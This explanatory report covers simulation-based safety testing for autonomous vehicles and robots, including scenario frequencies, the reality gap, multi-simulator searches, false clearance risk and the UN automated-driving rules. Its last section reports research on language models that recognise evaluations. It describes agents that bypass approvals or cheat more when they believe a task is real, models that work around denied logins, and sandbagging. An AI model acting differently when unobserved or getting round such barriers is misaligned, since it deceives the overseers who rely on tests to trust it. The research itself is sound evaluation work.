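Using equal groups makes the first fault much easier to find, because many more runs take place in the conditions where it occurs. It makes the second fault harder to find, because only a tenth of the runs are in daylight.

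A good reply to Zhao and colleagues is that scenario-based testing can estimate risk if the testers also know how often each scenario occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe such a method, though not as a reply. Recordings from ordinary traffic show how often each kind of scenario arises. Simulations then estimate how likely the vehicle is to crash in it and how badly people would be hurt. The testers multiply the three quantities and add up the results over all the scenarios in the operational design domain:

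$$\text{risk} = \sum_i (\text{frequency})_i \times (\text{probability of a crash})_i \times (\text{severity})_i.$$

This can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose every fatal crash begins with one dangerous situation, which occurs once in 100,000 miles. To stay below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a car must cause a death in fewer than about one in 900 such situations. Roughly 2,750 independent simulated encounters without a death would show this with 95% confidence, instead of 275 million miles of driving. Ordinary cars with recorders could measure how often the situation occurs to within 20% in about 10 million miles. If deaths could begin in twenty situations, each as common as this one, and the allowed deaths were split equally among them, each situation would need about 55,000 encounters, which is still manageable in a simulator.

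Knowing how often scenarios occur reduces the amount of testing needed, so errors in those frequencies directly affect the result. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) lists three inputs to the calculation: a tolerable rate for each level of severity, the frequency of each kind of scenario, and the probability of each concrete scenario within its kind. The paper assumes that others have already determined these values.

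The frequencies also depend on the system under test. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes this objection to an earlier study by de Gelder and colleagues, who took their frequencies from experienced human drivers on a set route. Other cars will cut in more often in front of a self-driving car that leaves long gaps than they did in front of those drivers. Similarly, a robot that waits in lift lobbies will meet more people than a porter who takes the stairs.

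Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including scenario-based testing, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. They found measures of scenario coverage in the literature but no published thresholds for how much coverage is enough. Song and colleagues interviewed driving companies and concluded that the most fundamental difficulty was judging whether the evidence is sufficient for release.

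Zhao and colleagues' criticism seems right for tests that end at a coverage target, since these don't yield a risk estimate. It doesn't rule out scenario-based testing when the scenarios' frequencies are known, for which their own paper gives a weighted formula. They add that the frequencies are hard to estimate and change over time, for example when new roads open, and that testing alone can't demonstrate extremely high reliability. Op den Camp and de Gelder follow a United Nations framework that combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release.

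### Weighting results by expected use

Software engineers have long estimated reliability this way. They use an *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each kind of input in actual use, much as $D$ does for scenarios. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to learned classifiers, including components of underwater and ground robots. It estimates the probability that a classifier is wrong on an input drawn at random from the profile. The paper distinguishes this *assessment testing* from *debug testing*, which aims to find as many faults as possible and hardly depends on the profile.

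The robot's overall reliability is its success rate under each kind of lighting, weighted by that lighting's share of deliveries. Its 1,000 runs break down as follows:

| Lighting | Share of deliveries | Hospitals tested | Successful runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 40% | 40 | 336 of 400 | 84% |
| Full electric light | 29% | 29 | 232 of 290 | 80% |
| Dimmed for the night | 30% | 30 | 171 of 300 | 57% |
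| Emergency lights | 1% | 1 | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The weighted average is 74%. Now suppose that one buyer wants the robot mainly for the night shift, with 70% of deliveries under dimmed lights, 15% in daylight, 14% under full electric light and 1% under emergency lights. With the same test results, the average for that hospital is

$$0.15 \times 84\% + 0.14 \times 80\% + 0.70 \times 57\% + 0.01 \times 10\% \approx 64\%.$$

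Reliability therefore depends on both the system and how it is used. As with the parked beds, not knowing exactly how often a condition occurs makes the estimate less certain. If the night share could be anywhere between 20% and 40%, the 74% could shift by about 2.4 points in either direction, however many runs the makers did.

A single hospital can't show how the robot performs under emergency lighting. If the makers instead tested 25 hospitals under each kind of lighting and reweighted the results, the overall margin would be only about a point wider, assuming the correlation within each group is still 0.5.

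### What to report besides the average

The makers should also report how much the success rate varied between hospitals. If the robot succeeded in fewer than half of its runs in 25 of the 100 hospitals, the buyer should know this, because the robot's success rate in the buyer's one hospital could be below the average.

The makers should also report the worst group's score, but the lowest of many scores is low partly by chance. Suppose they divide the 100 hospitals into ten groups of ten and the robot's true success rate is 74% in every group. With the same correlation, the lowest group will score about 58% on average. The makers can guard against this by defining the groups before the test and checking the worst one in new hospitals.

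Some groups contain too few scenarios to support any figure. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes reporting results by risk group and stating explicitly where a group has too little data. The paper tries this on a pedestrian detector, using 1,000 images from a car's camera. Only 0.2% of the images showed night scenes, so Hüger left night out of the results by group. The overall score alone would not have shown that the detector was almost untested at night.

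Hüger also ranked the images by risk and selected the top 200. In 98.5% of these, the program missed at least one pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34% of a random 200. Much of this difference comes from how he defined the measure, which counts an image only if it belongs to a risk group. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to none, so random selection could score only about 37%. The program missed a smaller share of the pedestrians in the high-risk images (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). Hüger warns against reading the measure as an unbiased estimate of general performance.

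The makers also have to state which conditions they left out and where they got their frequencies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the conditions behind a result are "part of the claim itself" rather than a qualification to add afterwards. They want evaluators to start with the claim they hope to support, then specify what they measured, how many opportunities there were for failure, which conditions the claim covers, how they recorded the data and who controlled the data. Their position paper covers accident reports and other data from deployed systems, and they haven't tried out the proposal. The argument applies at least as well to simulation, where the testers choose all the conditions. The makers' test supports a narrower claim than "The robot succeeds 74% of the time", which would apply to every hospital.

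Op den Camp and de Gelder would add documentation of the methods, including how the testers selected and sampled the scenarios and how they validated the simulation tools. A short statement of the robot's result could read:

> In simulation, version 14 of the robot delivered its load to the right ward within fifteen minutes, without touching anyone, in 74% of runs (95% interval: 68–80%). This does not meet the requirement of at least 70% success with 95% confidence. After freezing the version, the makers drew 100 hospitals at random from release 3 of their generator and ran the robot ten times in each. The interval allows for correlation between runs in the same hospital. In 25 of the hospitals, the robot succeeded in fewer than half of its runs. Under dimmed night lighting, which the makers had named as a separate group before the test, it succeeded in 57% of runs (30 hospitals, 95% interval: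 44–70%). Only one hospital had emergency lighting, so the makers make no separate claim about it. The frequencies of lighting, parked beds and visitors come from the records of six hospitals, but the share of visitors who walk towards the robot is an engineer's guess. The scenarios contained no corridors narrower than 1.6 metres, no fire alarms and no polished steel lift doors.

If the makers publish the results for each hospital along with this statement, buyers can apply their own frequencies, as the hospital with the busy night shift did. Outsiders can also check the interval and the choice of groups. Lin and colleagues observe that the organization with the best data about a system is often the one with a stake in the result. They would still include that organization in the evaluation, but they recommend openness about its methods, outside audits and, where possible, independent replication.

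## Checking simulated results against the real environment

The robot's makers could narrow the interval around their 74% by testing in more simulated hospitals, but this wouldn't correct the errors in their one simulator. Suppose the simulated laser scanner detects everything within range, while the real one often misses thin metal poles. The robot will then detect the drip stands every time, even if the makers move them around a thousand simulated wards. Unlike the steel lift doors, the drip stands are in the simulator, but varying their positions doesn't fix the model of the scanner.

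Write $\hat{J}$ for the simulated success rate, $b$ for the simulator's average error and $\varepsilon$ for the chance variation between samples of hospitals:

$$\hat{J} = J_{\text{real}} + b + \varepsilon.$$

Adding hospitals shrinks only $\varepsilon$. Suppose the robot would succeed in 68% of real deliveries, so $b$ is 6 points. With 100 hospitals, the margin of error was 6.4 points, and the interval of 68–80% just includes the true figure. With 1,000 hospitals and ten runs in each, the margin would be 2 points, and the interval of 72–76% would exclude the true figure, leaving the robot's makers more confident in a wrong answer.

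The makers can also vary the simulated scanner, for example by changing how often it misses a pole. As with domain randomization, this helps only if the range includes behavior close to the real scanner's, and they need measurements from the real scanner to know whether it does.

### Where simulation and reality differ

The reality gap has several parts, and testers check each in a different way:

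| Part | In the simulator | In the hospital | How to compare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The scanner registers every drip stand | It often misses thin poles | Record readings from matching positions |
| Physics | The load stays fixed to the robot | Heavy linen slides forward when the robot brakes | Send the same commands and compare the paths |
| Behavior of other actors | Visitors step aside within a second | Some stop to talk or touch the robot | Compare how close people come and how long they stay |
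| Timing | The robot reacts to a reading at once | It reacts 0.2 seconds later | Compare the times of readings, commands and movements |
| Test of success | A delivery counts when the robot reaches the ward | The robot has parked where nobody can unload it | Ask the nurses whether they got the load |

Small differences between the simulated and real environments can matter. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels another 24 centimetres if it reacts 0.2 seconds late.

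*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* distinguishes two ways such differences mislead testers. A simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures, which creates false confidence. One that is harder, or wrong in some other way, creates false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults the real system doesn't have. The same simulator can do both. The perfect scanner hides collisions with drip stands, while visitors who never look up might cause collisions that would not happen in a real corridor.

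The survey covers 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality for automated driving. About three quarters try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, other road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behavior or safety outcomes. Many of the studies could therefore show that simulated images had become more realistic without showing whether the car drives the same way or gets the same test result.

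The survey also distinguishes real data used to build a simulation from real data used to test it. The robot's makers might scan a real ward and reproduce every bed and door in their simulator. They would still need to run the robot in both places to get evidence that it behaves the same way in each, however convincing the simulation looked.

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on what the testers want to learn. The specialists whom Song and colleagues interviewed at nine driving companies said that a simulator can be good enough to test how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing its cameras. One of them added that the system under test can also differ from the one installed, because engineers often compress a neural network to fit the vehicle's computer, and the compressed network may behave differently. The hospital robot's simulated tests should therefore run the software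 in the form that will be installed.

Testers can find out which part of the gap matters most by replacing simulated parts with real ones. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small car on two indoor tracks. They compared four arrangements with matching tracks and obstacles:

- The car and its sensor data were both simulated.
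- The real car drove around the room but received simulated sensor data.
- The real car used its own sensors, and software inserted virtual obstacles into their data.
- The car, its sensors and the obstacles were all real.

Differences in sensing changed the car's driving more than differences in how it moved. The setup that put virtual obstacles in real sensor data came closest to the fully real one. That setup is useful for dangerous tests, since the hospital robot could drive through an empty ward while its sensors register virtual visitors. But the results come from a small car driven indoors, and according to the survey, physical tests on scaled-down vehicles don't by themselves establish what a full-size vehicle will do.

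### Searching for failures that recur in several simulators

Running a scenario in a second simulator is cheaper than a real trial. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, built this check into a search method called MultiSim. They used the driving simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey to test three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, a car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

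MultiSim uses the usual search loop but runs every candidate road in two simulators. It looks for roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane, and by similar distances, in both, and it favours roads unlike those it has already tried. It returns the roads on which the car strayed more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

The researchers kept the third simulator out of the search and used it to check the results. They selected failing roads of different kinds, ran each five times in it, and called a failure "valid" only if it occurred all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator.

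Part of this difference comes from how the rates were calculated. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two more simulators to count as valid, while a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. If each additional simulator confirmed 70% of failures regardless of the search method, MultiSim would score 70% and the single-simulator search $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$. A fairer comparison is with an older method that searches separately in two simulators and keeps the failures that occur in both, which scored 65%.

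The results also varied widely with the pair of simulators. When MultiSim searched with BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures it found were valid for one network and 98% for a second, but only about 25% for the third. BeamNG and Udacity were the best pair for the third network, with 80% valid, but only 55% were valid for the first. A tester with a new system would not know in advance which pair to use.

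All these figures use agreement between simulators in place of real-world results. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators reflects a real defect, and they ran no physical trials. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share some errors.

Requiring simulators to agree can also discard real failures. The SimFusion experiments paired a fast, crude simulator with a detailed one, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. Keeping only those failures would have discarded most of the failures that occurred in the detailed simulator.

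### Passes that fail in a real home

MultiSim examines failures. A company deciding whether to release a product also needs to know how far it can trust the passes. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured this for software that controls smart lights. They define *false clearance risk* as the probability that the system fails in reality, given that it passed in simulation:

$$\text{FCR} = \Pr(\text{real result} = \text{fail} \mid \text{simulated result} = \text{pass}).$$

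To estimate it, they ran the same commands in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home, where a camera watched the lights. Each trial turned a light on or off and checked the result after a set delay, as short as a twentieth of a second. The simulator passed all 240 trials on four separate questions, but the real home gave different answers:

| Question | Simulated passes that failed in the home |
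|---|---|
| When the command was reported complete, had the recorded state changed? | 240 of 240 |
| At the time of the check, was the recorded state correct? | 20 of 240 |
| At the time of the check, did the camera show the light in the right state? | 42 of 240 |
| Was the light in the right state after things had settled? | 0 of 240 |

The estimated false clearance risk is therefore 100%, 8%, 17.5% or 0%, depending on the question. In all 42 failures on camera, the command was to turn a light off, and the check came within a quarter of a second, while the light was still visibly on.

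The 17.5% rate depends on the delays the researchers chose. They would probably have found no such failures if they had checked only after half a second or more, and they would have found a higher rate if they had used more of the shortest delays. Most people don't mind if a lamp takes a quarter of a second to go out, but the finding matters more for an agent that checks immediately and acts on the result, or for a device such as a heater.

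Some of the mismatches in the home lasted much longer. When someone switched on a television without using the smart-home software, the software kept listing it as off. In the two cases that the researchers could time cleanly, the error lasted at least about 160 seconds, and an agent that relied on the list would have been wrong about the television for that long.

Zhan and colleagues also checked that the camera was reliable. Before each session, it had to show a clear difference in brightness between a light that was on and one that was off. They discarded two early sessions that failed such checks, one at dusk and one at midday. If a measurement was missing, they counted the trial as undecided instead of assuming that the home matched the simulator.

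Repeating the audit at two other sites with different equipment produced no false clearances on the three questions that didn't need split-second camera evidence. The devices at those sites confirm a change before the software records it, so the software couldn't record a change that hadn't happened yet. The risk of false clearance therefore depends on the installation as well as the simulator. The cameras at those sites couldn't time changes of less than a second, so we don't know from these trials whether lights stayed on briefly there, as they did in the first home.

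### What a second simulator can detect

Zhan and colleagues then tried a second simulator, S5-HES, on 160 of the trials whose real results they had stored. It works in steps of a tenth of a second, so in the 40 trials with the shortest delay it could not evaluate either what the software recorded or what the camera showed. In the remaining 120, its results matched SimuHome's. Both simulators passed 21 trials in which the camera had shown the light in the wrong state.

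The second simulator detected none of the failures that the first had missed. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the measured false clearance risk slightly, from 30 in 160 (18.75%) to 21 in 120 (17.5%), but only because it excluded the 40 trials that the second simulator couldn't evaluate.

This result seems to conflict with MultiSim, where simulators often disagreed and testers could learn from the disagreement, but differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. MultiSim started from failures, so its extra simulator helped remove false alarms, while SimVerity started from passes and looked for false confidence. A third simulator can confirm or reject that a car fails on a given road, but it can't reveal a problem that is missing from all the simulators.

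Pairs of simulators also differ in how independent their errors are. BeamNG models a car body that deforms and Donkey models a rigid one, whereas the two home simulators both seem to leave out the delay between a light receiving a command and going dark. Suppose two simulators each wrongly pass 10% of scenarios. They will both wrongly pass 1% of scenarios if their errors are independent, but 10% if they make the same errors, in which case the second simulator adds nothing.

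Finally, simulators were more likely to disagree on some tasks than on others. A small difference in steering can push a car over the edge of its lane, so driving simulators often give different results on borderline roads. Turning on a simulated light is so simple that both simulators passed every trial they could evaluate, and therefore never disagreed on those trials.

If two simulators disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the testers know where to investigate. The robot's makers could sensibly use a second simulator to decide which failures to investigate first. But two simulators can agree and both be wrong, so the makers need real trials to find out how many of their simulated passes they can trust.

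### Dividing a budget between cheap and detailed simulators

SimFusion chooses between a fast simulator and a detailed one for each scenario. To train the classifiers that make this choice, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. SimFusion then used the fast one only if the classifier put the probability of agreement between the two above 0.8, and used the detailed one otherwise.

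Across three driving scenarios, SimFusion made 3,085 detailed runs, 31% fewer than a search that used only the detailed simulator, and found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures on average. Collecting the training data for one of the two driving programs took 7.4 hours. Counting those hours raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

The classifier probably accounts for less of the gain than the fast simulator does. The researchers tested a version that chose a simulator at random for each scenario, and SimFusion outperformed it by only 17% for one driving program and 22% for the other. By these figures, random choice would still have found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

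The fast simulator also misses failures. Among its sampled passes, 20% failed in the detailed simulator in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in a highway scenario. These false clearance risks are measured against the detailed simulator, which may have errors of its own.

Testers who want a success rate instead of a list of failures can split the budget differently. They run many scenarios in the fast simulator, run a smaller random set in both, and use the second set to correct the first:

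$$\hat{J}_{\text{detailed}} = \underbrace{\bar{J}_{\text{fast}}}_{\text{many scenarios}} + \underbrace{\overline{(J_{\text{detailed}} - J_{\text{fast}})}}_{\text{scenarios run in both}}.$$

Suppose the hospital robot succeeds in 80% of 2,000 fast simulations, each of a new hospital. The makers run another 200 hospitals in both simulators. The robot succeeds only in the fast simulator in 8% of these hospitals, and only in the detailed one in 2%. The correction is therefore −6 points, and the estimate is 74%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 200 detailed runs alone would have given a standard error of about 3.1 points. The reduction in error is larger when the two simulators disagree less often, and it disappears when the fast simulator's results have little relation to the detailed one's.

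### Choosing and running real trials

Real deliveries are slower and more expensive than detailed simulations, but the makers can use them in the same way, as a small sample that corrects a larger one. They can't rebuild a randomly generated hospital in brick, so they need to start from real ones:

1. Find several hospitals that played no part in building the simulator. Plan a set of deliveries in them, scan the wards and set up a matching simulation of each delivery.
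2. Freeze the robot's software, the simulator and the test of success. Run every planned delivery in simulation and store the results.
3. Draw some of the simulated passes and some of the simulated failures at random for real trials.
4. Add trials in places where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, and report their results separately.
5. Check that the cameras and other instruments can detect the failures of interest.
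6. Run the real deliveries, and record what the robot sensed, what it did and when.
7. Compare the results of each pair, and then the recordings, to find out which part of the gap caused any difference.

Step 2 stops the makers from adjusting the simulation after they see how the real delivery went. For dangerous deliveries, they can use padded dummies or virtual visitors.

For step 4, the makers can look at scenarios that the robot only just passed. In the MultiSim experiments, predicted disagreements between simulators lay mostly between the roads where cars passed and those where they failed, where a small error in a simulator is enough to change the result. The makers should also include conditions where they have reason to doubt a particular model, such as a ward full of drip stands.

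Earlier real trials can help with this choice too. Zhan and colleagues grouped their trials by the question asked, the device path and whether the light was going on or off. For a group with $n$ simulated passes, of which $k$ failed in the home, they estimated the false clearance risk as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n + 1}.$$

Six failures in 12 trials gives an estimated failure rate of 50%, and no failures in 12 gives about 4% rather than zero. The researchers fixed these estimates before using them to predict failures when a door sensor controlled a lamp, a setup they had not yet tested with real devices. In all eleven test sessions, their predictions were more accurate than a simpler forecast that ignored the question being asked.

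The eleven wins are weaker evidence than they appear because all the sessions took place in one home, and six of the last eight produced identical results. In seven of those eight, when the researchers controlled the lighting, a plain record of each device's past delays predicted better than their method. The passes came from the home's own software running with virtual devices, so this experiment didn't test predictions about SimuHome's passes. A table of past results by condition is still a reasonable way to decide which simulated passes to check first.

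Suppose the robot's makers plan 300 deliveries and the robot succeeds in 222 of them (74%) in simulation. They carry out 75 in reality:

| Simulated result | Planned deliveries | Real trials | Real successes | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 222 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Fail | 78 | 25 | 3 | 22 |

The false clearance risk is 6 in 50, or 12%, with a 95% interval of about 5–24%. Three of the 25 simulated failures were false alarms. The estimated success rate for all 300 deliveries in reality is

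$$0.74 \times \frac{44}{50} + 0.26 \times \frac{3}{25} \approx 68\%.$$

The raw success rate, 47 out of 75 trials or 63%, is lower than the 68% estimate because the makers tested a larger share of the simulated failures than of the passes. If the trials are independent, the margin of error on the 68% is about 7 points. If many of them took place in the same hospital, the margin is wider, for the same reason as with repeated simulated runs.

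The makers next examine the six false clearances. If the robot clipped a drip stand in four of them, and the recordings show that the scanner didn't register the poles, the fault lies in the sensor model. They can then correct the model and rerun the simulations. But the correction fits the simulator to these 75 trials, so a better match on the same trials would be weak evidence that it has improved. They need new real trials to check the corrected version.

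Matching trials is harder for software agents, because an agent may do something different in each run. In SimVerity, two custom-built agents took the planned actions in only 52–88% of simulated runs. When an agent turns off the wrong light in one run of a pair and the right one in the other, testers can learn little about the simulator from the difference between the results. They should count such pairs separately and report their number.

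### Returning field failures to the tests

A few dozen trials won't include every problem that thousands of deliveries a week will expose. Song and colleagues propose a testing process whose last stage updates the scenario set with evidence from operation, including failures, moments when a person had to take over, and situations nobody had met before. They built the process from what the nine companies told them and have not yet tried it in a project.

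The makers of the hospital robot could start with a report that it knocked over a drip stand during a night delivery. They save the logs, rebuild the scene in the simulator with the same corridor, lighting, load and software version, and run it twenty times. If the robot avoids the simulated stand every time, the simulator lacks whatever caused the accident. The makers shouldn't add the scene to the tests yet, because every future version would pass it too.

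Once the makers have corrected the scanner model and the old software fails in the rebuilt scene, they can use the scene as a regression test. They can vary the thickness of the pole, the robot's speed and the angle of approach to find out how far the problem extends. They should give some variants to the developers and hold others back. Otherwise, the developers may fix the problem only in this corridor and leave the robot unable to detect poles elsewhere.

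The makers should use a field failure to revise their estimate of how common a condition is only if they also know how often the condition occurs without a failure. Ten accident reports that mention drip stands don't show how many deliveries go past one. The makers can estimate this from a random sample of ordinary deliveries, which they need anyway to calculate how often the system fails in use in situations it passed in simulation.

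Getting evidence from the real environment can be the hardest part of checking simulated results. One interviewee described trouble obtaining complete logs from vehicles in other regions, where staff sometimes had to transfer the data by hand. Rules on moving data across borders may require local storage and the removal of personal details. Another interviewee described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and could not be reproduced under the same conditions. The interviewees had no general solution to this problem. The makers can list those failures as unexplained and check the list when a similar report arrives.

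### How UN vehicle rules combine the evidence

Regulators are starting to require several of these kinds of evidence together for automated vehicles. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP article in The Korea Herald, explains that countries approved identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

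The proposal for the 1998 agreement requires manufacturers to validate a vehicle through virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also operate a safety management system, document a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the vehicle can do the whole driving task safely), and monitor and report on vehicles after deployment. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

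These requirements fit the division of work described for the hospital robot. A manufacturer can run thousands of dangerous situations in simulation, repeat a sample of them on a track to check the simulated braking and sensing, and use road tests to encounter events nobody scripted. Monitoring after release then records the failures and ordinary journeys that the earlier tests lacked.

A draft guidance document gives explanations and examples to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) notes that it adds no new obligations. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as the start of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation" of the technology. WAM expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote,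 while a UN official told AFP that they would take effect in January 2027.

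## When the system can tell a simulation from deployment

The hospital robot responds to its scanner's readings the same way whether the scanner is real or simulated. But a language model can recognize signs that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may act differently as a result.

Suppose the hospital also uses a language-model agent to order medicines. Its testers want to know how often it gets around a missing approval, so they generate a thousand variants with different drugs, wards and software faults. But every variant has patients with names like "Test Patient 14" and a mailbox that nobody has used before. The agent treats 95% of the simulated jobs as tests, and only 5% of real jobs. It bypasses the approval in 1% of the jobs it treats as tests and in 10% of the others. The rates of bypassing are then

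$$\text{simulated: } 0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 1.45\%, \qquad \text{real: } 0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 10\% = 9.55\%.$$

Another hundred thousand variants with the same signs would only measure the 1.45% more precisely.

Held-out scenarios would expose ordinary scenario overfitting, but not this problem. The ordering agent does equally well on familiar and held-out variants, so its generalization gap is zero. To see any difference inside the simulator, the testers would have to vary the signs of simulation, for example by giving some variants realistic names and a mailbox full of old messages.

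A model can also perform worse in a test than it would in deployment. It may act carelessly because nothing in the test has real consequences, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

### What gives a test away

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says models can recognize a test from clues such as inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behavior. The company adds that an environment convincing to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

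*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) compared six small open models. To recognize a test, the smallest relied on the prompt's format, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation as a whole. If this holds for commercial models, which are far larger, rewording prompts won't be enough to hide a test. But large models also use format when it is informative. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

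### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of yes answers. The paper summarizes these scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

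Asking about tests may make a model say "test" more often. If this raises all scores equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but the effect may be stronger for some transcripts than for others. A score also depends partly on the style of the real transcripts the researchers collected, since all the models that judged them found those written by Claude models more like real use than those written by other models. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

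A second method is to search the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, for remarks about being in a test. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognizes a test, since it can do so without saying so in writing. A third method is to look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on this activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. This result doesn't show that the models use the distinction when they act, because the classifiers may be detecting a difference in topic or format.

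The second and third methods can give very different results. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal activity suggested awareness of being tested in 6.8% of turns in a set of test conversations, while the model expressed it in only 0.3%. In another 0.8%, the model expressed awareness without the internal signs. Reading only the text would have missed more than nine in ten of the turns with internal signs.

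### How common it has become

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that expressed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. That year, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

The latest figures come from system cards, in which companies describe their tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found expressed awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

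*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that a judge linked internal signs of awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. That is up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Because it counts only transcripts with such a link, the figure isn't comparable with Apollo's. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behavior, so a reader can't tell how to adjust the other results.

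### Whether awareness changes behavior

The direct way to test whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is in a simulation is to change what it is told and keep everything else the same. The LessWrong author peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It also measures the effect of telling a model about the test, which may be stronger than the effect of the model's own suspicion.

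Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests in Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes their finding that this modestly increased some misbehavior, mainly cooperation with misuse. Tests may therefore have made the model look slightly too safe. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, it would also wonder this about real users' requests, and the tests were accurate.

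The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and at similar moments in real coding sessions. In the test, an agent meets a barrier, such as a denied login, and should not work around it. Infobae reports that all six models respected the barrier less often in the test than in real sessions, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Runs in which the model guessed the purpose correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs in which it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. This may be because a model that suspects a planted instruction has a reason to ignore the warning. The tests and real sessions were only approximately matched, so some of the gap between them may come from differences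 in the tasks.

Testers therefore can't correct a score by assuming that models always behave better when they recognize a test. They can instead run a sample of scenarios with and without a statement that the scenario is a test, as peralice did. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the other results, but a small one would be weaker evidence for trusting them, since the model may have recognized the test without being told.

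### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids many artificial signs by starting from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
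2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has yet listed.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each listed kind, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The researchers checked whether GPT-5.2 recognized these replays by running it on its own past conversations. The table gives the share of conversations or test runs that showed each sign:

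| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replays | Tests for scheming | SWE-Bench coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
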